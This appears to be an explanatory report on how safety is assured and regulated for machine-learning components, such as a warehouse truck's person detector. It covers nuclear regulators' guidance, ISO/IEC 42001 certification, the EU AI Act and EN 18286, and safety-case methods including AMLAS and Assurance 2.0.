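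Monitoring whether a picture is suitable for a network is much harder. Adelard suggests changing the surroundings instead. An operator can install lamps and use an ordinary sensor to check that they are bright enough, so no software has to judge whether each picture is too dark.

Adelard's guidance on a network's own signs of uncertainty is even more cautious than that of ISO/IEC TR 5469. It advises against relying on confidence values at all during operation. It also says operators should not depend heavily on software that detects unfamiliar inputs, because that software has many of the same problems as the network it monitors.

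For some tasks, conventional software can check an answer that it could not have found. An AI might plan the movements of a robot arm, and a simulation could then test each plan for collisions before the arm moves. The AI could be wrong 99 times in 100 and still be useful, provided that the simulation is accurate enough to reject the bad plans. This method does not work for a stop like the warehouse truck's, because the truck has no time to test an answer first.

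### How mature is the technology?

Adelard considers AI technology as a whole still relatively immature. It says AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, and it calls the problems of defining correct behaviour and testing it "effectively insurmountable" today for all but the simplest applications. It lists 11 research topics, including monitoring, the limits of testing and how systems change over time.

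This judgement is about what developers can demonstrate, and a network could be more reliable than anyone can show. It rests on general reasoning about learned models, not on measurements of AI in nuclear plants. The argument is strongest for networks that interpret images and weaker for small models, such as the one that calculates the truck's braking distance.

The companion document, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), reached its second version in February and its final one in March. Adelard says there that AI standards are not mature enough to be a solid foundation for assessing systems in use, and that the nuclear industry is still early in the first phase of the plan. The route map rates the risk of a system by the effect of a failure and by whether anybody would notice it:

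| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failure is undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

The table leaves out how often failures occur, because this may be hard to estimate for a learned model. It also leaves out how much time remains to act after a failure is detected. An operator may notice at once that a robot has dropped a container of waste, but it is then too late to prevent the drop. Adelard lists the ability to control a failure as an additional factor, and for such a robot it could matter more than detection.

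Adelard recommends that the regulatory framework cover systems that inform, advise or have limited control before it covers fully autonomous ones. The route map then describes four kinds of deployment: systems with minimal safety risk, systems that the wider plant can easily keep within bounds, systems that it cannot easily keep within bounds, and tightly constrained AI in safety-critical roles.

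### The British, Canadian and American paper

Nuclear regulators in three countries had set out similar ideas earlier in *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). They state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. It sorts AI into four regions by how autonomous the AI is and how significant its failure would be. AI that helps people design or maintain safety systems falls into the third region, where people can check its output before using it. AI that controls or protects a reactor falls into the fourth, where there may be no time to check.

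Their main engineering advice is to use the simplest suitable technology, because engineers can analyse its failures more easily. If an operator wants to use AI, simple conventional equipment should prevent the AI's unknown failures from causing harm. The operator should also check the AI against existing standards, identify which parts do not apply and fill the gaps. An AI assistant in a control room, for example, would still have to meet the standards for control rooms and for software.

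AI can affect safety even when it is outside the safety systems. In one example, a program analyses maintenance records and recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, each of which triggers the reactor's protection system. An AI controller caused the same problem at the chemical plant by making the shutdown valve act more often.

CNSC, ONR and NRC also give an example in favour of AI. Workers who handle radioactive material through gloves in a sealed box receive some radiation. An AI doing this work might damage the box, but the regulators say this risk may be negligible compared with the reduction in workers' exposure. The designers would still have to plan how to recover from a failure, since sending in a worker to repair the damage could cancel the benefit.

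### Who decides, and on what evidence?

| | Aviation in the EU | Medical devices in the US | Nuclear power in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Aviation law, and special conditions for individual projects | Device law, and the terms of each authorisation | Licence conditions and the duty to reduce risk |
| Not binding | EASA's concept papers and current proposals | FDA guidance and ISO/TS 24971-2 | The Adelard studies and the three regulators' paper |
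| Use today | Certification projects; mainly assistance to people | More than 1,000 devices | None in critical safety functions as of April 2024 |
| Main evidence | Data, learning process and tests, linked to the aircraft's safety assessment | Risk management and measured performance | A safety case for the whole system |
| Who decides | EASA | FDA | The operator makes the case and ONR judges it |

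Aviation, medicine and nuclear power rely on different evidence partly because they tolerate different failure rates. A study of 900 patients can show roughly how often a program misses an eye disease, and doctors can compare the result with the care patients would otherwise get. By the 3/λ rule, an aircraft maker would need three billion failure-free flight hours to show fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Aviation and nuclear regulators therefore depend more on evidence about how developers worked and what happens when the network fails.

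All three approaches still require a decision about each particular product. A medical manufacturer proposes its own limits, and the FDA accepts or rejects them. EASA can write a condition for one aircraft. The nuclear regulators say that if one of them accepts an AI system, the other two need not accept a similar one. In ONR's own trial project, more than 20 people from ten organisations worked through four examples from industry, but the findings are not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team will assess any real system (ONR, 2026).

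The three industries would differ in how they handle retraining a network that performs badly on dark pictures. An American medical manufacturer with an approved plan can test the new version and release it. Under EASA's proposal, an aircraft manufacturer would put the update through a controlled change process. A British nuclear operator would have to revise its safety case and might have to repeat the hazard analysis as well as the tests.

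## Do AI management certificates and the EU's AI standards show that a system is safe?

Makers of aircraft and medical devices have to convince a regulator that each product is safe, while a maker of warehouse trucks more often has to convince customers. Certification companies now offer such a maker a certificate for how it manages AI, and the EU has recognised its first standard for providers of high-risk AI. The certificate and the standard can both produce useful evidence about how a company works, but neither limits how many people the truck's neural network may fail to detect.

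### What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cover?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to run part of its work. According to *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, a page from UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, the standard covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. It applies to any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI, so the truck's manufacturer and a bank with a chatbot would follow the same requirements.

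An auditor who visits the manufacturer might ask who approves a new version of the network, how the company identifies risks, and what happens after a customer reports a near miss. The auditor would then check the records to see whether staff followed the procedures.

Suppose two truck manufacturers both have good procedures. Each writes down a limit on how often its network may miss a person, tests every version against that limit and reviews the results. The first manufacturer allows one miss in 100,000 people, and the second allows one in 100. Both could get the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the standard sets no maximum miss rate. If ten people an hour cross each truck's path, the second manufacturer's network may miss somebody every ten hours. The first manufacturer's network may miss somebody every 10,000 hours. Unless something else stops the truck, that rate is still 200 times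 the truck's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

In a notice, UKAS described the standard as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe". An audit of management cannot support that claim. UKAS also said in the notice that certification gives confidence that organisations manage their risks effectively, which is more defensible.

### The case for certifying processes

Defenders of these certificates can argue that a company without sound processes is unlikely to make a safe product. For example, a truck manufacturer that does not know which version of its network each customer runs cannot recall a bad one. Defenders can also argue that many companies lack such processes. Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, reports BSI research in which only 24% of business leaders had an AI governance programme.

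A better argument comes from functional safety, where assessors applying IEC 61508 also judge software largely by how its developers worked. An assessor who accepts this kind of evidence for the brake controller should give it some weight for the network too.

Suppose a company retrains its network 20 times, and two of the new versions are dangerously worse than the old one. Its release test catches 90% of such versions. If staff always run the test, an average of 0.2 bad versions reach customers. If they skip it for one release in four, the average rises to 0.65. An auditor who makes the company run the test every time therefore prevents more than two-thirds of the bad releases that would otherwise have reached customers.

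Now suppose the test catches only 10% of bad versions, perhaps because the test pictures show nobody crouching. The company then releases 1.8 bad versions if it always runs the test and 1.85 if it skips the test one time in four. Running the test every time makes almost no difference when the test is poor. A management audit is much better at finding a skipped test than a poor one.

The comparison with IEC 61508 also fails here, because that standard ties the developers' work to a particular hazard and safety integrity level and lists techniques that engineers have used for decades. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to manage its risks but does not specify which tests will find a network's blind spots. The lack of a certificate or anything equivalent is a reason to worry about a supplier, but having one is only a weak reason to trust a particular truck.

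### Who may issue a certificate?

Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers need a way to tell whether the issuer is competent. Accreditation provides one by adding a check on the issuer.

| Subject of the check | Who does the check | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The truck's manufacturer | A certification body, such as BSI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The certification body | An accreditation body, such as UKAS | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with additions in ISO/IEC 42006 |
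| An individual auditor | A body that certifies people | ISO/IEC 17024 |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of management systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for audits of AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links its specific competence criteria for staff to this being a new certification market. The contents list from ISO (2025) also includes conflicts of interest, follow-up audits and the withdrawal of certificates, and two of the three annexes concern audit time. A minimum audit time matters because certification bodies compete for customers and can charge less for shorter audits.

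Accredited certification is now available in the UK. During its pilot, UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were nearing completion and another 12 were progressing. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first to gain accreditation. ISOQAR followed, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA says it is accredited too. The pilot has since ended, and UKAS now handles applications routinely. BSI (2026) reported in March that it also has Dutch and American accreditation.

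BSI helps write the standards, sells copies of them and sells certification against them. Accreditation is meant to control the conflicts of interest this could create, and UKAS assesses impartiality as well as competence. But UKAS checks how BSI audits management systems, not the truck's network, so its accreditation of BSI adds no information about the network's miss rate.

### What did the UK government find?

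The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, describes a young market of unclear quality, with more than 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 employees. It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

The government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance:

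| Option | What it would check | The government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | The skills of individual people | The most promising in the near term, though a regulated profession would be premature |
| Process certification | A method, such as a performance test or bias audit | Premature, because good practice is still emerging |
| Accreditation | The competence of assurance firms | Limited for now, because few suitable standards exist |

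The government warns that certifying a method could suggest a consensus that does not exist. In the truck's case, if a certification body approved one way of testing person detectors, buyers might assume that experts agreed on it. The certified firm might also keep using that method after somebody found a better one, because changing a certified process takes time and money. The roadmap cites a survey on the certification of cybersecurity products, in which approval took an average of six months to a year.

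The roadmap left certification of AI products out of its scope, although a product certificate is the kind that the truck's buyer would find most useful.

Assurance firms told the government that they struggled to find staff with the right mix of skills. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train auditors themselves because relevant courses are expensive and offer little practical help. To assess the truck, a firm would need people who understand machine learning, braking and machinery law, and few people know all three.

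Assessors may also be unable to get the information they need. Suppose the manufacturer buys its network from a supplier that treats the training pictures as a trade secret. An assessor who sees only documents can check that the supplier ran a test, and one with access to the network can run new pictures through it. But the assessor needs access to the training data to check whether the supplier tested the network on pictures it was trained on. The roadmap suggests secure environments in which auditors could examine a system without copying it, transparency standards, and guidelines on what firms should share.

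The AI Assurance Consortium promised in the roadmap started work in June 2026. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs it. Its tasks for the first year are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurance firms need, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) by techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group. techUK said that there was demand for assurance but not yet a profession that could deliver it credibly.

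The roadmap found that, in September 2025, no UKAS-accredited organisation certified people's competence in AI assurance. But PECB (2026), a training and certification company, reports that UKAS has since accredited it to do so, on 18 August 2026. Its schemes cover people who implement ISO/IEC 42001 or audit against it. An auditor certified under them should recognise a missing procedure, but may have no experience of testing a camera network.

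### How does the AI Act treat safety components?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

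A network that triggers the truck's stop is clearly a safety component, and one that reads pallet labels is not. The design in which a network steers and a laser scanner stops the truck is harder to classify. Steering is automation, but a truck that steers badly can hit someone. The manufacturer could reply that the scanner prevents this. The definition does not specify whether to consider the steering failure with or without the scanner, so a court or regulator may have to decide. TR 5469 classifies this design more clearly, giving it its own usage level, C.

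The Omnibus also changed how the rules reach different products:

| Product | How the AI Act's requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Medical devices | Directly, together with the law on medical devices |
| Machinery, including the truck | Through AI requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation |
| Aircraft | Through aviation rules, whose authors must take the requirements into account |

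Before July 2026, machinery was in the same group as medical devices. The Commission now has to write AI requirements for machinery, which must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a consistent level of protection. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, data, accuracy, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. The truck's manufacturer will therefore find its duties in the Machinery Regulation, but they have not been published yet.

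### Which standards is JTC 21 writing?

EU product laws usually set broad goals and leave the technical details to standards, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI standardisation*. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. A harmonised standard is supposed to turn such a goal into requirements that a manufacturer can carry out and an assessor can check.

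According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, a manufacturer that follows cited standards gains a presumption of conformity only for the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof".

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, in ten fields, and their joint committee JTC 21 took on the work. The fields most relevant to the truck are:

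| Subject | Question for the truck | Last recorded state |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Does the company control how it develops and changes the network? | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | Which hazards could the network cause, and how does the company reduce them? | prEN 18228, a working draft in October 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | Could someone tamper with the training pictures? | prEN 18282, a draft in mid-2026 |
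| Data | Do the pictures show everyone the truck may meet? | No citation known |
| Accuracy and robustness | How often does the network miss people, and does it still work in low sun? | No citation known |

The standards have arrived in an unhelpful order for assessing the truck. The finished one covers the company, while no cited standard yet covers the accuracy and robustness of the truck's network. Some of the others may deal more directly with the product. According to CEN's *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a solution achieves a given security goal. A similar criterion for people the network fails to detect would help the truck's assessor much more than another procedure.

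The gap also affects whether manufacturers can assess their own products. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. For products under the AI Act's direct rules, the Omnibus keeps this option only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. EN 18286 alone does not cover them all, so the option is largely unavailable until the other standards or substitutes arrive.

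Outsiders also find the drafting hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked for more openness from the organisations that write these standards.

### What does EN 18286 add?

EN 18286 specifies a quality management system for AI providers, mainly those who sell high-risk systems. JTC 21's draft went out for comment on 30 October 2025, and national bodies finished voting on 11 June 2026. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the British edition on 24 July and linked the standard to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system.

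The Commission has since cited the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the citation applies from 14 October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October.

In the October 2025 draft, available through CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), "quality" means compliance with the AI Act's requirements, rather than customer satisfaction or better performance than competing products.

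The draft still addresses the product more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It covers an AI system's whole life, including design, testing, data, suppliers, changes and monitoring after sale. It also distinguishes verification from validation. If the truck's specification allows one missed person in 10,000 encounters, verification shows that the network meets this limit. Validation also has to show that the limit is adequate for a truck operating around people, which it may not be. That is the right question to ask, but the provider has to look elsewhere for a method of answering it.

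The draft lets providers meet each technical requirement with harmonised standards, the Commission's specifications, other standards or a solution of their own. Its example is a company that makes fall detectors and develops its own technical approach from an in-depth risk assessment. The truck's manufacturer could do the same for its person detector. Allowing this is sensible while standards are missing, but it means two manufacturers could again follow EN 18286 with very different limits.

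CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped shape the standard. The announcement says the standard turns legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes. An auditor can verify that a company has a process for reporting deaths and serious injuries. That process begins only after an accident has happened, though it should help prevent another with the same cause.

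A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have done some of the work required by EN 18286, and an annex to the draft of EN 18286 maps one standard onto the other. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as a practical framework for governing AI and demonstrating conformity. However, conformity with the quality-management rules does not establish the truck's miss rate, and neither does the certificate.

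### Why did the EU postpone its high-risk duties?

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus moved both dates:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

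Late standards were an explicit reason for the postponement. The European Union's text says that their delay made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the lack of standards and alternative guidance threatened the effective application of the rules. It gives equal prominence to the late creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks. Finished standards would have removed only part of the case for postponement, because manufacturers would still have had too few assessment bodies.

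The postponement gives standards writers more time, but it also lengthens the period in which products can reach the market under the old rules. For example, if the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays lawfully sells one copy before 2 August 2028, it can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The text does not specify whether retraining on new X-rays is a significant change. If it is, the maker could be discouraged from correcting a known weakness, because the correction would bring the program under the full rules. Otherwise, the maker could replace everything the program had learned and still treat it as the old design.

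### Do the European standards meet KAN's demands?

KAN brings together German employers, employees, public authorities and accident insurers to influence standards on safety at work. KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025) makes seven demands, which are a useful test because they start from the risk of harm to workers.

| KAN's demand | How far the European standards meet it |
|---|---|
| Committees for particular industries should wait for the general AI standards and build on them | Partly. The EU plans to work in this order, but most of the general standards are unfinished |
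| Standards should respect national rules on the humane design of work | Probably, so far. EN 18286 addresses providers of AI, not employers |
| Risk management should concern harm to people, not risks to the organisation | Yes in the definitions of draft EN 18286; the detailed standard is unfinished |
| AI decisions that affect workers' safety should be reasonably explainable | Not yet |
| Committees should adapt established functional-safety methods to AI | Not in EN 18286 |
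| Developers should both avoid errors and control those that remain | Only in general terms |
| The whole system must stay safe when its AI makes a wrong decision | Not in EN 18286 |

The draft EU standards succeed most clearly in how they define risk. KAN objects to standards that treat risk as something an organisation may accept in pursuit of a goal. A company might benefit from launching a truck early, for example, but a worker in the aisle would be exposed to the danger without benefiting. Draft EN 18286 instead defines risk in terms of harm, as functional-safety standards do. It takes this definition from prEN 18228, the draft risk-management standard, so the two should be consistent.

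KAN's demand that industry committees wait for the general standards is harder to defend now than it was in May 2025. Waiting prevents the machinery and medical committees from writing conflicting rules for similar networks. But if the general standards remain delayed, the committee for warehouse trucks has nothing to build on. The Omnibus lets machinery manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards until there are standards under the Machinery Regulation, which helps only where the AI Act's standards exist.

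KAN's demand about the whole system would make the most difference to the truck. KAN wants proof that a wrong decision by the AI cannot lead to unsafe behaviour, and it wants the system to switch to a safe state if the overall risk becomes too high. If the network alone triggers the stop, failing to detect one person can lead directly to a collision, so the design does not meet this demand. If a laser scanner can also stop the truck, the design may meet it. The same quality management system would satisfy EN 18286 for both designs, and none of the clause headings in the draft standard mentions safe states or integrity levels.

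KAN does not say how much overall risk is too high either. It also concedes that established functional-safety methods cannot yet describe and evaluate every kind of AI, and it wants developers to decide case by case how far those methods help. The planned specification TS 22440 comes closer to meeting KAN's demands than anything JTC 21 has finished, because it combines AI with functional safety. But it is an international document, so following it would not give the truck's manufacturer a presumption of conformity in the EU unless it became a harmonised standard.

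## How is safety argued when no standard settles the matter?

No finished standard limits how many people the truck's network may miss, so the manufacturer has to choose a limit and be ready to defend it. Under British law, companies are expected to do this for any new technology. Companies usually present the defence as a safety case, and researchers at the University of York have published a method, AMLAS, for writing one about a learned component.

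### A law that sets goals

Most of the safety law that HSE enforces in Great Britain comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. In a statement on AI that includes its plans for 2026/27, HSE says the law therefore applies whatever the technology. If a use of AI affects safety at work, somebody must assess the risks, including cyber security risks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also supervises the market for workplace machinery, so its remit covers the truck's manufacturer as well as the warehouse.

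A safety measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would reduce. In an invented example, a truck works 50,000 hours over its life, and one in fifty failures to stop kills somebody. If tests show only that the network fails less than once in 10,000 hours, the company has to allow for five failures and about a one-in-ten chance of a death. A £4,000 laser scanner that catches nearly everyone the network misses is clearly worth fitting. If the company could show that the network met the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the chance of a death would be one in 2,000. The scanner would then cost about £8 million for each death it prevented, and the company could reasonably dispute whether the law requires it.

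HSE planned to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. It wants companies to eventually manage AI risk like any other risk, rather than as something novel.

The IET recommends arguing from first principles where no standard exists. It organises its advice around ten "pillars of assurance", including hazard analysis, data, security, human factors and maintenance. It warns that the pillars can conflict. For example, encrypting a camera's images would protect them from tampering but could delay an emergency stop that depends on them.

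The IET advises developers to derive the specification from the hazards, even if it would be cheaper to derive it from the data they already have. It says a data scientist should take part in the hazard analysis, because safety engineers may not know how a model can fail. Many systems will also need a conventional, rule-based layer that keeps the AI within safe limits. The IET thinks testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate even the least demanding failure rates in current standards, so developers will need other arguments too. It adds that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

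### Claims, arguments and evidence

HSE's statement calls for a risk assessment and suitable controls, but does not mention safety cases. A safety case also sets out why the controls are enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three kinds of content in a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is a document or result that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

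Suppose the claim is that the truck can always stop within two metres. The evidence is a report of 200 braking tests, in which the longest stop took 1.6 metres. The argument might be that the testers used the heaviest permitted load, the most worn brakes that maintenance allows and a wet floor, so stops in normal use should be shorter. Without the argument, a reader could not tell whether the tests were hard or easy.

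*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers often use to draw safety cases as diagrams. Claims appear as goals, which branch into smaller goals until each one rests on evidence. Assumptions have their own symbol, so a reviewer can find them quickly. In the braking example, one assumption would be that the warehouse follows the maintenance schedule.

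### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is an assurance process designed to run alongside development, mainly for models trained on labelled data before they enter service. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) present it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

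In the earlier truck design with the laser scanner, the scanner catches all but one in 1,000 of the people the network misses, so the network is allowed 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour. If ten people an hour cross the truck's path, the network can miss no more than one person in 20,000.

| Stage | What it must produce | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component that do not depend on the technology | Fail to detect a person in the truck's path at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour |
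| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements on the model's performance and robustness, and the results of checking that they are the right ones | Miss a person for more than five images in a row in at most one encounter in 20,000, whatever the person's posture |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, three separate datasets, a log of how they were made, and validation results | Pictures of every posture in every part of the warehouse |
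| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and the developers' test results | The network, and the reasons for its detection threshold |
| 5. Verification | Results for every requirement, and a log showing that the work was independent of development | Tests by a separate team on pictures the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors or assumptions, and the results of testing the model inside the system | Tests on the truck's own computer |

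Each stage also produces part of the written argument, and together these parts form the component's safety case. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem at a later one.

The second stage of AMLAS has to make up for the lack of a conventional specification. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) surveys ways of doing this. AMLAS suggests checking the resulting requirements by expert review or simulation. For example, engineers could simulate a truck whose detector is exactly as bad as the requirements allow and count how often it hits someone. If it hits people too often, the requirements are too weak, even if every real network meets them.

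In the third stage, developers check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues show how quickly completeness becomes impractical. A detector for 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction has 16,856 combinations to cover. Developers may leave some out but must justify the gaps.

The verification data must stay hidden from the developers. If they learn that the network misses a worker in one picture, they can train it on that picture and remove the failure without fixing the general weakness. The people who collect these data should also try to make the network fail, for example with pictures of a crouching worker in dark clothes when the sun is low.

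Verification can include mathematical proof, but developers have to translate a result about pixel changes into conditions that matter in use, such as rain. Paterson and colleagues give the example of thickening simulated fog until a road-sign detector no longer meets its requirement. The developers then have to show that real fog will stay below that level. They could test dust on the truck's lens in the same way.

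The 2025 version of AMLAS also adds a final stage, in which developers record what they assumed about the computer, software libraries and surroundings, and check whether the real ones differ. They also plan two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component while it works, for example with a sensor that reports when the warehouse is too dark. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements still make sense, which they might not if staff started riding scooters between the shelves.

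### A safety case for the truck

The top claim could be: "In this warehouse, with the lights on and the speed limited to 1.5 metres a second, the truck fails to detect a person in its path at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour." The example leaves out the controller and brakes. Existing standards cover these, and they would need their own share of the allowed failure rate.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
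| The network misses a person at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour | The AMLAS safety case, including 6,000 hours of test driving without a miss |
| The scanner detects at least 999 in 1,000 of the people the network misses | 3,000 staged encounters with test figures that the network fails to detect, in all of which the scanner stops the truck |
| These limits make the risk acceptable | Hazard analysis, risk assessment and a review by people who work in the warehouse |
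| The truck and the warehouse stay as they were in the tests | A light sensor, a speed limiter, control of software changes and near-miss reports |

The claim about the scanner is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose one in fifty of the people the network misses is lying on the floor, and the scanner detects only half of those lying down. The scanner then fails to detect at least 1% of the people the network misses, and the truck exceeds its limit tenfold. If all the test figures were standing, the 3,000 encounters would not reveal this, and repeating the same tests would not help.

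The engineers should therefore choose test figures that resemble the people the network misses. But a network that meets its requirement misses so few people that the engineers have hardly any examples to copy, and after 6,000 hours without a miss they have none. They have to work out from the hazard analysis who might be invisible to both devices, and somebody may still think of another case after the truck is in service.

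A good AMLAS case for the network would not reveal this weakness. AMLAS takes the requirement from the first stage as correct, and that requirement already relies on the scanner. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption and leave its defence to the safety case for the whole system. York has separate eight-stage guidance for whole-system safety cases, called SACE, which Lloyd's Register Foundation describes as sitting above AMLAS.

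### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

A system that learns by trial and error has no fixed set of labelled pictures to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) therefore adapts AMLAS into AMLAS-RL, in which the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification.

They tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and spend little time in unsafe zones. The developers tested the trained vehicle first. A verification team then ran its own tests, some of which started the vehicle close to the obstacle.

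| Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 trials) | Verification, random starts (500 trials) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

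The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage to revise the plans. The result supports having a separate team that looks for difficult situations.

The passes are less convincing than they look. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 63%. The average time in unsafe zones can also be within the limit when some missions exceed it. If a quarter of missions spent 40 steps there and the rest spent eight, the average would be 16, but one mission in four would break the limit. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

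### Templates for AI safety cases

Lee and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research agency CSIRO, offer reusable templates because writing every safety case from scratch is too slow for AI systems that change often. They sort claims by how each limits the developer's promise. An absolute claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a purpose, while a marginal claim is only that it is at least as safe as something else. Other claims depend on operating conditions, or on something the system cannot do, such as move machinery.

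Safety arguments come in several kinds, and some are much stronger than others. An argument from guidelines, for example, might say that a system follows the company's safety framework, and that no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. It follows logically that the system poses no unacceptable risks, but a sceptical assessor would want the company to prove the second claim.

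Comparative arguments can weaken with repetition. Suppose the truck's manufacturer accepts each new network if it misses at most 10% more people than the last one. After seven updates, the network could miss almost twice as many people as the original, even though every version passed. The manufacturer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed limit.

Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. The example shows how the templates apply to a real system, but a mistake by that system would lead to an unfair contract rather than an injury. The templates still need to be tried on a system that could injure people, such as the truck.

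### Assurance 2.0 on self-driving cars

Assurance 2.0 is a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that adds "defeaters" to a safety case. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false, and the developers have to refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to AV2.0, Wayve's single-network driving system. To avoid leaving anything out, they divided the safety case into requirements, testing and the time after release. They split these phases into 15 steps and examined the people, machines, methods, materials and environment of each step. Each of the resulting 75 items also needs an argument that its evidence is good enough, so a complete case has at least 150 parts, which they tracked in spreadsheets.

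The published case study covers the documents used for requirements, the people who do the testing and the methods for monitoring cars after release. Much of its evidence is about the organisation. For example, it cites the test manager's CV, and a report that checks the CV, to show that the manager is suitable. The case study shows that a company can fill in the structure for a car that has no separate pedestrian detector, but not how often the car fails to stop for a pedestrian.

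### Can a safety case be trusted?

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, so they may collect evidence for their claims and stop looking for evidence against them. Chen and colleagues list this confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not fully solved. They also note that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made.

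The main reply is to use defeaters, which are specific doubts about a claim. One defeater for the claim about the truck's scanner would be that all the test figures were standing. The manufacturer could repeat the tests with figures on the floor, mount a second scanner lower down, or record the danger as a remaining risk, which the assessor can reject. This works much better if somebody outside the project writes the defeaters, because a developer can choose doubts that are easy to answer. Long lists of required topics, like the one in UL 4600, help for the same reason.

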